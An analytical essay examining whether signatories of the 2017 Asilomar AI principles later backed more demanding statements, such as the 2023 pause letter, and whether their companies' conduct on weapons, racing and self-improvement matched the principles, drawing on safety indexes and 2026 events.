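Defenders of open letters can concede that signing took little effort and still claim that it was useful. One of their arguments is that a public list creates common knowledge of support for the principles, which may help people coordinate. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) gives some theoretical support for this. It models firms deciding whether to enter an industry with room for only one, and finds that costless, non-binding talk makes it less likely that more than one will enter. However, the talk achieves only partial coordination, and even a small conflict of interest prevents full coordination.

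AI companies have a large conflict of interest. Seeing other laboratories' names under principle 5, on avoiding a race, could help if each laboratory is willing to be careful as long as the others are, but it would change nothing if each would rather go faster whatever the others do. It is also somewhat unclear what becomes common knowledge. Alexander's account of the 2017 conference supports the idea that researchers learned from each other's applause that safety research was acceptable. The 2023 interviews point to the risk that a list of names can also spread a false belief. Readers had taken the pause letter's signatories for a united group, when they disagreed about nearly everything except speed and regulation.

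Famous signatures may also have made long-term risk a respectable topic for academics. Walsh's remark about a growing community is evidence that one participant felt a change in January 2017, though he credited the whole conference and was speaking within weeks of it. Any effect outside the field was slow to appear. In 2018 the House of Lords committee still considered such risks a distraction from mundane ones. By the time officials took superintelligence seriously, AI had improved so much that it is hard to credit the 2017 signatures with much of the change.

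The best-supported claim is that signed principles give critics a text to quote. FLI itself used the principles this way in the pause letter. Blue and Hogan point out that the letter opens by quoting principle 20, which calls for planning for advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources", and then states that this level of planning isn't happening. The principle was useful there because FLI could present it as something the field had already accepted.

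The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* also contains a more effective quotation, from OpenAI. OpenAI had said that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and that the most advanced projects should agree to limit the growth of computing power. The letter responds, "We agree. That point is now." OpenAI had identified itself as the kind of developer its statement applied to, and had described two actions that outsiders could check. Principle 20 names nobody and describes no action, so critics could accuse only the world in general of falling short.

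A quotable text also makes a signature riskier for the signatory over time. A charge of hypocrisy did very little harm in 2017, when nobody was looking for breaches, and it does more each time a critic compares the text with a company's behaviour. The critic still has to find behaviour that the wording clearly rules out.

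## Who signed later statements that asked for more

If signing the Asilomar principles in 2017 showed commitment, signatories should have kept signing later statements as the requests became harder to meet. As a rough test, of ten prominent signatories, seven signed the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons, and seven signed a 2023 warning about extinction from the Center for AI Safety, a separate non-profit. Only three are known to have signed FLI's 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI training, and two are known to have signed its 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

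### What each statement requested

| Statement | Date | Request | Who had to act | Latest count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons pledge | July 2018 | Laws against lethal autonomous weapons, and no part in making, trading or using them | Governments and the signatories themselves | 5,218 |
| Pause letter | March 2023 | At least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI laboratories, or governments if a pause did not come quickly | 31,810 |
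| Extinction statement | May 2023 | Priority for reducing the risk of extinction from AI | Nobody in particular | Hundreds at release, no running total |
| Superintelligence statement | October 2025 | A prohibition until two conditions are met | Nobody in particular, though only governments can prohibit | 134,015 |

The Future of Life Institute announced its *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* on 18 July 2018 at an AI conference in Stockholm. Principle 18 had called only for avoiding an arms race, but the pledge's signatories called for laws against weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Because such laws did not yet exist, they also promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of these weapons. DSIAC's *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018) points out that some signatories had already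 urged the United Nations to consider regulation, but had never before promised individually not to develop the weapons.

According to the Future of Life Institute, more than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed by the time of the announcement. Google DeepMind signed as a company, which no company is known to have done for the Asilomar principles. The Icelandic institute IIIM, whose own policy already ruled out such work, also signed. Google as a whole, Facebook, Apple, Microsoft and OpenAI are not on the list of organisations.

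The pledge was a real but narrow commitment, since a signatory could still sell AI to an army in which a soldier approves each strike. Rick Smith, who heads the Taser maker Axon, was able to sign it. Google's staff gave up even less by signing, because the company had announced its own rule against AI weapons the month before (it dropped the rule in 2025). The count of 5,218 is slightly too high, because FLI's filters did not catch every duplicate. The computer scientists Andrew Barto and Edson Prestes each appear twice.

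FLI's letter of March 2023 asked for a more immediate sacrifice by calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include all the key developers. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. If the laboratories did not act quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium.

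Very few of the people who signed would have had to stop anything. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) reports that more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors had signed by the end of March, but describes the developers able to train such systems as "a very small pool of actors". The request was demanding for the head of a software company or a university department only because it was controversial, whereas the head of OpenAI or DeepMind would have had to give up half a year of the company's main work.

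On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety released its *Statement on AI Risk*, a 22-word sentence that calls reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that it left out how to reduce the risk and who should be responsible for doing so. The statement is blunter about the danger than anything in the Asilomar principles, but its request is no harder to meet than principle 21, which at least demands planning and mitigation.

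The statement was deliberately short. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, explained that in a longer text "people might object to small details". In the Fortune column *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, Meyer (2023) suspected that the lack of detail also attracted company heads because it let the statement emphasise the power of their technology without limiting what they could do later. Both explanations may be right, since a statement that proposes no remedy avoids disagreement over remedies and does not commit its signatories to any.

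The Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked for more than a pause in its October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a "prohibition" on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the plan has "strong public buy-in". Principle 23 had already said that superintelligence should serve widely shared ethical ideals, but a company could judge for itself whether it met that condition. The 2025 statement requires the agreement of scientists and the public instead, although FLI did not specify how to measure either.

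The statement had almost 65,000 signatures by the time of the Future of Life Institute's newsletter that month. A later count of 71,390 included 5,000 from a matching petition by the campaign group Ekō, and the most recent total on FLI's website is 134,015. That is more than 23 times the total for the Asilomar principles, although the request is far more severe. A demanding text can evidently attract many signatures if most signers would not have to give anything up themselves. The test therefore has to rest on particular people rather than totals, especially people whose work the requests would have interrupted.

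### Ten signatories compared

A dash in the table means no signature is known, which is weaker evidence than a documented refusal. The names for the weapons pledge and the extinction statement come from their signatory lists, and the names for the other two come from announcements and press reports.

| Signatory | Position in spring 2023 | Weapons pledge | Pause letter | Extinction statement | Superintelligence statement |
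|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | Google DeepMind | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Shane Legg | Google DeepMind | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Inflection AI | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI | – | – | Yes | – |
| Jeff Dean | Google | Yes | – | – | – |
| Yann LeCun | Meta (formerly Facebook) | – | – | – | – |
| Elon Musk | Tesla and SpaceX | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Peter Norvig | Stanford University | – | – | Yes | – |
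| Yoshua Bengio | University of Montreal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stuart Russell | University of California, Berkeley | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Six of the ten held senior posts at companies developing advanced AI in spring 2023: Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman, Sutskever, Dean and LeCun. None of the six is known to have signed the pause letter, but four signed the extinction statement about two months later. Of the four who did not hold such posts, three signed the pause letter and three signed the extinction statement.

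This is the most useful comparison in the table because those texts appeared only two months apart. Hassabis was running the same laboratory in March and in May, and he probably already knew about the risk of extinction in March. The main difference was what signatories were asked to support. The laboratory leaders were willing to sign an alarming description of their own technology, but not a proposal that they stop training larger models for six months.

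Sam Altman and Dario Amodei fit the same pattern, although Altman is not known to have signed the Asilomar principles. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists both among the laboratory heads who signed the statement. Altman had publicly criticised the pause letter.

The academics Bengio and Russell signed all four statements, but this is weak evidence of firmer commitment among academics, because two people are a small sample and these two were unusually close to the project. FLI's staff consulted them while writing the pause letter, so it would have been strange if either had refused to sign it. The other signatories learned of the letter only when FLI asked them to sign. Musk, the third person in the table who signed it, had paid for FLI's first research programme and had no system near the level of GPT-4 to pause.

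Other academics were less consistent. Norvig is known to have signed only the extinction statement. Anca Dragan, then a professor at Berkeley and one of the nine signatories whom FLI quoted in 2017, signed the weapons pledge and the extinction statement but is not known to have signed the pause letter. Hassabis had the same record up to that point, but unlike him, she had no laboratory to protect. So although company leaders avoided the requests that would have hurt their companies, some people with nothing to lose also seem not to have signed.

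Blue and Hogan name Meredith Whittaker among the critics who did not sign the Asilomar principles in 2017. She signed the weapons pledge the following year, so indifference is unlikely to explain why she did not sign the principles.

### Disagreement with the remedy

Altman, who did not sign the pause letter, objected that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". The complaint is fair. The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4", and FLI only later, in its answers to questions, suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a measure. But as Meyer observed, the sentence Altman signed in May had even less nuance, which suggests that vagueness was not his main objection.

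Vagueness in a request to stop can cause problems because a laboratory needs to know which training runs the request covers, whereas people can call something a priority without defining it. Altman stated in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. If so, a six-month pause might have restricted the company less than it appeared to, at least at first. It would still have been a public commitment, with outsiders checking, and OpenAI would have lost the freedom to change its plans.

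Ray Kurzweil of Google, one of the eleven signatories FLI singled out in 2018, published a similar objection. He thought the letter's threshold was too vague to be practical and feared that those who paused would fall behind companies or countries that didn't. He then signed the extinction statement. Someone can be committed to safety and still refuse to sign the letter because they believe a pause would let less careful developers take the lead.

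After a false report that LeCun had signed the pause letter, he wrote on Twitter that he had not and that he disagreed with its premise. According to DW, he did not sign the extinction statement either, unlike Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, with whom he had shared the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize. He argued at the time that it was too early to discuss how to make superhuman AI safe because nobody yet had a design for an AI as capable as a dog.

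LeCun's position doesn't contradict his 2017 signature. Principle 21 requires efforts against AI risks to be "commensurate with their expected impact", so a person who expects almost no impact can accept the principle and do almost nothing. LeCun and Bengio could therefore both accept it, although by 2023 they disagreed about whether there was an emergency at all. They split over the later statements because each one presupposed an answer to that question.

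### Employers and competitors

Working for a company can also keep someone from signing. According to Meyer, Hinton avoided criticising any company while he worked for Google. He signed the extinction statement after leaving. Tom Gruber was at Apple when FLI publicised his support for the Asilomar principles. He had left by March 2023, and he signed the pause letter. Neither case proves that an employer forbade anything, but both men were freer to sign after they left.

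This explanation works less well for the heads of laboratories. Hassabis answered to Google's parent company, but he was not a junior employee, and Google apparently did not object to alarming language, since its senior executives James Manyika and Marian Rogers Croak also signed the extinction statement. An employer that accepts a comparison with nuclear war but not a call for a six-month pause is protecting its plans more than its reputation. Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs* reported that engineers working for DeepMind were among the early signatories of the pause letter, which suggests that the laboratory had no effective ban on staff signing it. The report may be wrong, however, because FLI admitted that people had maliciously added false names before the letter's official release.

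The Center for AI Safety said in its press release that executives from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed, but leaders from Meta had not. Meta's absence may reflect a company-wide position. LeCun's own views are enough to explain why he didn't sign, but not why Meta's other leaders didn't. They may simply have agreed with him.

FLI was more sympathetic to the laboratories. It believed that their leaders would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure.

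But FLI asked for a pause that included all key developers, so a laboratory head could have signed the letter without promising to stop alone, and could have added that the company would pause when its rivals did. No head of a leading laboratory is known to have made that offer in response to the letter. Perhaps they doubted that rivals would keep their word, or thought that even a conditional promise would frighten investors. They supported cooperation under principle 5 but did not support this specific proposal for it.

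### Changed beliefs

The pause letter came six years after the Asilomar conference, and the superintelligence statement came eight years after it. People may have changed their minds in that time, so whether they signed the later statements is weaker evidence of what they believed in 2017. Someone who didn't sign again may have sincerely held a view in 2017 and later dropped it, while someone who did may have become worried only after the conference.

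Bengio may be an example. When FLI asked him about the principles in 2017, he talked about sharing the prosperity that AI would bring. By May 2023 he was describing several ways AI systems might come to pursue goals that conflict with humanity's interests, and DW reports that he wanted to ban AI from acting in the real world for now. His 2025 signature fits his 2023 concerns much better than his 2017 comment.

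Even then, Bengio did not reject superintelligence altogether. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* quotes his comment on how "to safely advance toward superintelligence". He wanted scientists first to find designs that could not harm people, and the public to have a stronger say. Russell, as quoted by The Decoder, denied that the statement was a ban in the usual sense and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures. Both readings are milder than the word "prohibition" suggests, and they probably made the statement easier to sign.

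The 2025 list included some company executives. The newsletter names Emad Mostaque, who had previously run the image-generation company Stability AI, and Peng Zhang. But none of the company leaders in the table is known to have signed. By then several of their companies had made superintelligence an explicit goal, so signing would have meant those leaders were asking governments to forbid what their own companies planned to do.

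A single missing signature proves little. Musk signed the pause letter, which warned of losing control of civilisation, but not the much milder extinction statement two months later. This does not show that he objected to calling extinction a priority, since he may have been busy or unwilling to join a list with his rivals at the top. The comparison between March and May 2023 is more persuasive because several laboratory leaders made the same choice at the same time.

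Most of these signatories signed later statements that asked little of them, but not those that would have required them to slow down. They may have agreed with the principles in 2017 without being willing to slow down, but they could also have sincerely believed that a pause would fail. Altman's and Kurzweil's objections make the second explanation reasonable for some of them. Under either explanation, an outsider could not have used a 2017 signature to predict support for a specific restriction.

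### The same form in 2026

In late 2026, company leaders and governments again turned to general statements. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November (*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, The Next Web, November 2026). The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

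The Paris Call goes further than the Asilomar principles in that companies signed it in their own names. If OpenAI breaks a promise in it, nobody can reply that only an employee signed. The promises are loose. Signatories support outside testing "where appropriate", without saying who decides when it is, and agree to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The alerts are the easiest part to check, because if a serious incident later became public, people could ask whether the company had warned the others.

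Less than four weeks later, on 4 December, the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that brings together leaders from Europe and the United States, published ten principles for the responsible development of AI. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports that they grew out of a September meeting that the king hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. Representatives of technology companies, government and academia then developed the text in confidential discussions. Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had representatives at the launch.

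As in 2017, organisers invited prominent people to a secluded place, kept the discussions private and published a short list of aims. Under the principles, AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design", humans must always remain in control, and developers must address "potential existential risks". AI should also serve the environment and expand fulfilling work. The principles are not legally binding, and there is no known list of companies that have signed them. As at Asilomar, attending the launch is even weaker evidence of support than signing.

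Hassabis, who had signed the Asilomar principles almost ten years earlier, called the new ones an "important initiative". He also warned that "we need to give ourselves the time and space to get the science right" and that the time left to do so was getting shorter. He wanted at least ten times as much money and talent to go into safety and security research. This request is more specific than any of the quoted principles, and an outsider could check whether Google DeepMind followed it. His call for time is close to the reasoning behind the pause letter, which he had not signed, but at the launch he did not offer to stop training or give a date by which anyone should.

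The king asked for "more rapid and practical implementation" of the principles. Earlier that week, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had told a parliamentary committee that he wanted leaders of the G20 group of large economies to ratify a global agreement on AI at their summit in Manchester. Britain takes over the group's presidency in January 2027, so any binding duties would have to come from the negotiations over that agreement.

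## What leading signatories and their companies did afterwards

The behaviour of signatories and their companies is a more direct test of commitment than another signature, but it is harder to interpret because individuals, not companies, signed the principles. Demis Hassabis, for example, is responsible for his own conduct and for much of what Google DeepMind does, but Google's management can overrule him, and outsiders would rarely learn of it.

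Most of the principles are also too vague for anyone to show that a company has broken them. Any company with a popular chatbot can claim to meet principle 14, which says AI should benefit as many people as possible, and nobody could prove that the chatbot violates principle 11, on human dignity. Principles 18 (weapons), 5 (racing) and 22 (self-improving systems) are specific enough to compare with what companies have done, though all three leave room for argument.

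The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem. Crediting good conduct to signing would require comparing signatories with similar people who didn't sign. The closest match is Sam Altman, who is not known to have signed, but he attended the conference and ran OpenAI alongside Ilya Sutskever, who did sign. When OpenAI and Google DeepMind take the same step at about the same time, competition or public pressure explains it at least as well as signing does. Some signatories had also formed their views before 2017. Later summaries count Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, as a signatory, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) dates his work on AI's risks to 2016, so the conference may not have influenced Anthropic's safety work at all.

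A signatory's breach of a principle is more informative than compliance, because it shows that signing was not enough to prevent the breach. A signatory who complies might have done so without signing.

### Google's promise about weapons

Google once had a rule on weapons that outsiders could check. In June 2018 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a list of AI applications that the company would not pursue. According to Data Center Dynamics, the list included weapons and any other technology whose main purpose or use was to injure people or directly help injure them. It also ruled out surveillance that violated international norms. Thousands of Google employees had protested that spring against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Their protest is more likely to have led to the rule than the Asilomar principles, which had been public for more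 than a year by then.

Google dropped the rule on weapons from its AI principles on 4 February 2025. Love, Solon and Alba (2025), in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, report that a passage headed "AI applications we will not pursue" had disappeared from the company's page. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement with James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google.

Hassabis and Manyika said the 2018 principles needed updating because the technology had evolved, according to TRT World's *Google quietly drops its promise to keep AI out of warfare* (2025). They also described a "global competition" for AI leadership in a complicated geopolitical landscape, and argued that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that companies and governments with shared values should work together. Their post did not mention the promises that Google was removing. When AFP asked about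 them, a spokesperson simply referred to the post, according to AFP's report in Fortune (2025). AFP also noted that Pichai had attended President Trump's inauguration a few weeks earlier, though the timing alone doesn't establish a motive.

Senator Edward Markey replied in a letter to Google, which his office published. He wrote that the post came closest to acknowledging the change in its promise to "pursue AI responsibly", which he called vague. His criticism was fair, because the old rule named things that Google would not build, and an outsider can't test whether a company is being responsible in general.

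Google did not break principle 18 by dropping the rule, because the principle covers only an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. Hassabis and Google DeepMind also signed the 2018 pledge against such weapons, and neither is known to have withdrawn from the pledge or built such a weapon. Google's reasoning is more awkward for Hassabis than the decision itself, because Google cited competition, and arms races start when each side drops its limits because it expects the others to do the same. A serious counterargument is that less scrupulous governments may end up with the better weapons if companies in democracies refuse to help their own governments. But every participant in a race can argue this way, and principle 18 provides no way to decide who is right.

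The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade AI companies on safety, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses but gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic still limits autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, so its policy is closer to principle 18 than Google's current policy is. The experts nevertheless criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed many civilians.

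These four companies employed different numbers of signatories, at different levels of seniority, but all moved in the same direction. FLI no longer relies on company promises in this area. In February 2026, after an ultimatum from the US Department of War, FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, argued that safety and basic rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and asked legislators to write such limits into law.

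### Cooperation and the race

Under Principle 5, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and they have done so to some extent. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of advanced AI, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The forum publishes technical reports on safety frameworks, partly to help its members keep their voluntary commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for public evidence of cooperation among 16 companies and found that nine shared information with other companies and seven belonged to a forum that passed on information about risks.

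Exchanging information is the easiest kind of cooperation because it doesn't slow anyone down. Some companies had also promised to stop if their systems approached specified danger thresholds, even if no other company stopped. By the summer of 2026, according to FLI's panel of reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped those promises, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the panel called this "moving the goalposts". Stuart Russell, a panel member, said that companies were now planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

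A conditional promise is easier to defend than Russell's remark suggests. A company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful rival, and principle 5 calls for cooperation rather than unilateral sacrifice. But if every company will stop only when the others do, someone has to negotiate a joint stop. The companies weakened their unilateral promises without first agreeing on a joint one.

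In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Commenting on the statement, Sutskever warned that such measures would work only if countries took them together, and could make things worse if done badly.

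On Saturday 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. According to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night. Two of them, Hassabis and Elon Musk of xAI, had signed the Asilomar principles. Two days before Amodei's call, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had publicly opposed slowing down.

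The first joint agreement after that exchange was a much milder White House accord, which six AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary text on internal controls, audits and board oversight. These measures can improve how a company manages itself, but they don't limit how fast it develops AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

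On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic, acting alone, had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long initial stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. Security here mainly means protecting the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run it. No incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) adds that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

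Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic delayed one training run but did not stop its research, so most of the work toward stronger systems continued.

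The two assessments are compatible because they measure different things. Six weeks may be a large part of one company's lead over its rivals, and risking that lead is better evidence of commitment than a signature that risks nothing. But the delay hardly changes when somebody builds a dangerous system, and principle 5 is meant to make that development safer. The delay may not have hurt Anthropic much with investors either. ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on 19 November, rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, though other news may have contributed.

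The delay is also much smaller than the six-month pause that FLI asked all the key developers to take in 2023. Amodei still considers a general pause "infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes people can build it safely. Lifland would pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown.

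According to ABC News, METR, an independent non-profit that had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks of research in late 2026 would achieve roughly what twelve weeks had achieved in late 2025. A delay of weeks therefore gives up more progress than it used to, but people also have less time to deal with each new risk.

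Amodei's theory relies more on competition than on the cooperation that principle 5 describes. In his "race to the top", a company adopts a responsible practice that attracts good staff and customers, which pushes its rivals to copy it. He tells new employees to inform the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and he finds that those companies then become much more interested in it. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting story but objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race for superintelligence as well as one for better safety practices. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate.

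### Plans to automate AI research

In 2017, when recursive self-improvement was a distant possibility, the drafters placed it among the "longer-term issues". Companies now plan for it openly. In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an intern-level automated research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company has handed more of its work to AI. Until 2023, people wrote all the code and documents. They then began copying short pieces of code from chatbots, and later used agents that wrote and edited whole files. Agents now run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. Anthropic's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. More code does not necessarily mean better research, but METR's researchers also believed that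 help from AI explained much of the company's acceleration. Anthropic says that full recursive self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable.

It is unclear whether principle 22 applies to any of this. The principle covers systems "designed to recursively self-improve" in a way that could bring rapid growth, and a company could say that it designed its coding agents to help engineers. Amodei, as Lifland quotes him, describes self-improvement as a broad spectrum, from AI models doing routine jobs such as writing code to filter data, to each model building the next without any human intervention or understanding. He thinks that last extreme would be "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company. He is stricter about it than principle 22, which would allow it under sufficiently strict control.

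Amodei wants a law that would make companies wait after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve later ones. He suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could lengthen. Anthropic will voluntarily try a shorter wait. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future systems. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei presented this as a small first step towards a speed limit.

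Researchers can keep using the previous model during the 14-day wait, so they lose less than 14 days of progress. Suppose the old model lets a team work 2.5 times as fast as it would without AI, and the new model raises this to 3 times. During the wait, the team completes 35 days' worth of unaided work instead of 42. With the new model, it can make up the difference in a little over two days. If the old model only made the team 1.5 times as fast, catching up would take seven days. The wait therefore delays a company most when a new model is a large improvement on the last one, which is also when caution is most useful.

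Two groups have estimated the effect over a whole series of models.

| Measure | Lifland | Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks' delay to full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks' to automation of nearly all white-collar work | 37 days' delay to superintelligence |
| 60-day wait | – | 126 days' delay to superintelligence |
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months' and 3.5 to 5 months' delay to the same two stages | – |

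*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's own model, so the two sets of figures do not independently confirm each other. The estimates also rest on assumptions that favor the policy. Lifland assumed that the longer wait began in January 2027 and applied to every incremental improvement, and he stresses that the results are uncertain. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two that he had said could greatly reduce the risk.

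Opinions of the 14-day trial differ. Lifland calls it "non-negligible" and thinks it is useful practice for longer waits. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the companies to a driver doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who he thinks should stop. He had taken Amodei's first essay as a proposal to slow to about 50, but after reading the second he revised that figure to 85.

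RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, thought critics were overlooking what else Anthropic was giving up. The company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety work. If that shift lasts, it may matter more than either delay, because it changes what the company's scarcest staff work on.

Hassabis and Musk both endorsed Principle 22's call for "strict safety and control measures" in 2017, but the companies' published rules on control have obvious gaps. FLI's reviewers recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override its internal Safety Advisory Group, and that it assess the risks of internal use before a model is widely used inside the company. Google DeepMind has extended its safety framework to internal use, but the reviewers could not tell which body, if any, could halt a deployment without executives' approval.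 They found no data from xAI on how well its models perform AI research, and no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision.

### Two attempts to measure company conduct

Wang and colleagues made the most systematic study of whether AI companies keep voluntary promises. They examined eight commitments that companies began making to the White House in July 2023. The commitments covered red-teaming (testing by people who try to make a system misbehave), information sharing, security, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, labels for AI-generated content, public reports, research on social risks, and work on society's greatest problems.

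The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on each, using only what the companies themselves had made public by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 75.6 per cent of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The average company met 53 per cent of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 per cent, and Apple, which had joined a year later than the first companies, scored lowest, at 13.3 per cent.

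The average is partly a result of the wording. Companies scored 92.2 per cent on labelling AI-generated audio and images, but many passed only because they made no systems that generate either. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. But companies scored nothing for good work they did in private, and there are sensible reasons to keep some security measures secret.

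Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. Eleven showed no public evidence of it, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft met two of the three indicators, and none met all three. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another, but only the lower figure fits these company scores. Amodei named the same weakness as a main reason for his delay in 2026, more than three years after Anthropic promised the White House that it would protect its weights.

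The first seven companies to join averaged 69.0 per cent, and the eight that joined two months later averaged 44.6. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already suited the first group's business practices. The Asilomar principles may likewise have attracted people who were already careful, since they gave up the least by signing. Companies where well-known signatories had worked ranged from OpenAI, which scored highest, through Google (76.7 per cent), Meta (66.7) and IBM (53.3) to Apple, which scored lowest. Some of those signatories, including Tom Gruber of Apple, had left by then, but one would not expect such a wide spread if employing a signatory made a company keep its promises.

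The study covers only companies that made commitments, so it can't show whether the commitments changed what those companies did. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what counts as fulfilment and require companies to report on it, partly so that outsiders can tell what the companies would have done anyway.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *AI Safety Index* for summer 2026 covers nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas. FLI collected evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey. Seven experts graded each company by area, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and FLI averaged their grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

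| Company | White House commitments met, 2024 | Index score, 2026 | Overall grade | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind (Google in 2024) | 76.7% | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 66.7% | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| xAI | Made none | 0.65 | F | F |

The Chinese companies Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87) scored between Meta and xAI, while DeepSeek (0.47) and the French company Mistral (0.33) had the lowest scores. Existential safety, the area closest in subject to principles 21 and 22, was the industry's weakest. FLI reports that reassuring public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI do not match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It concludes that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

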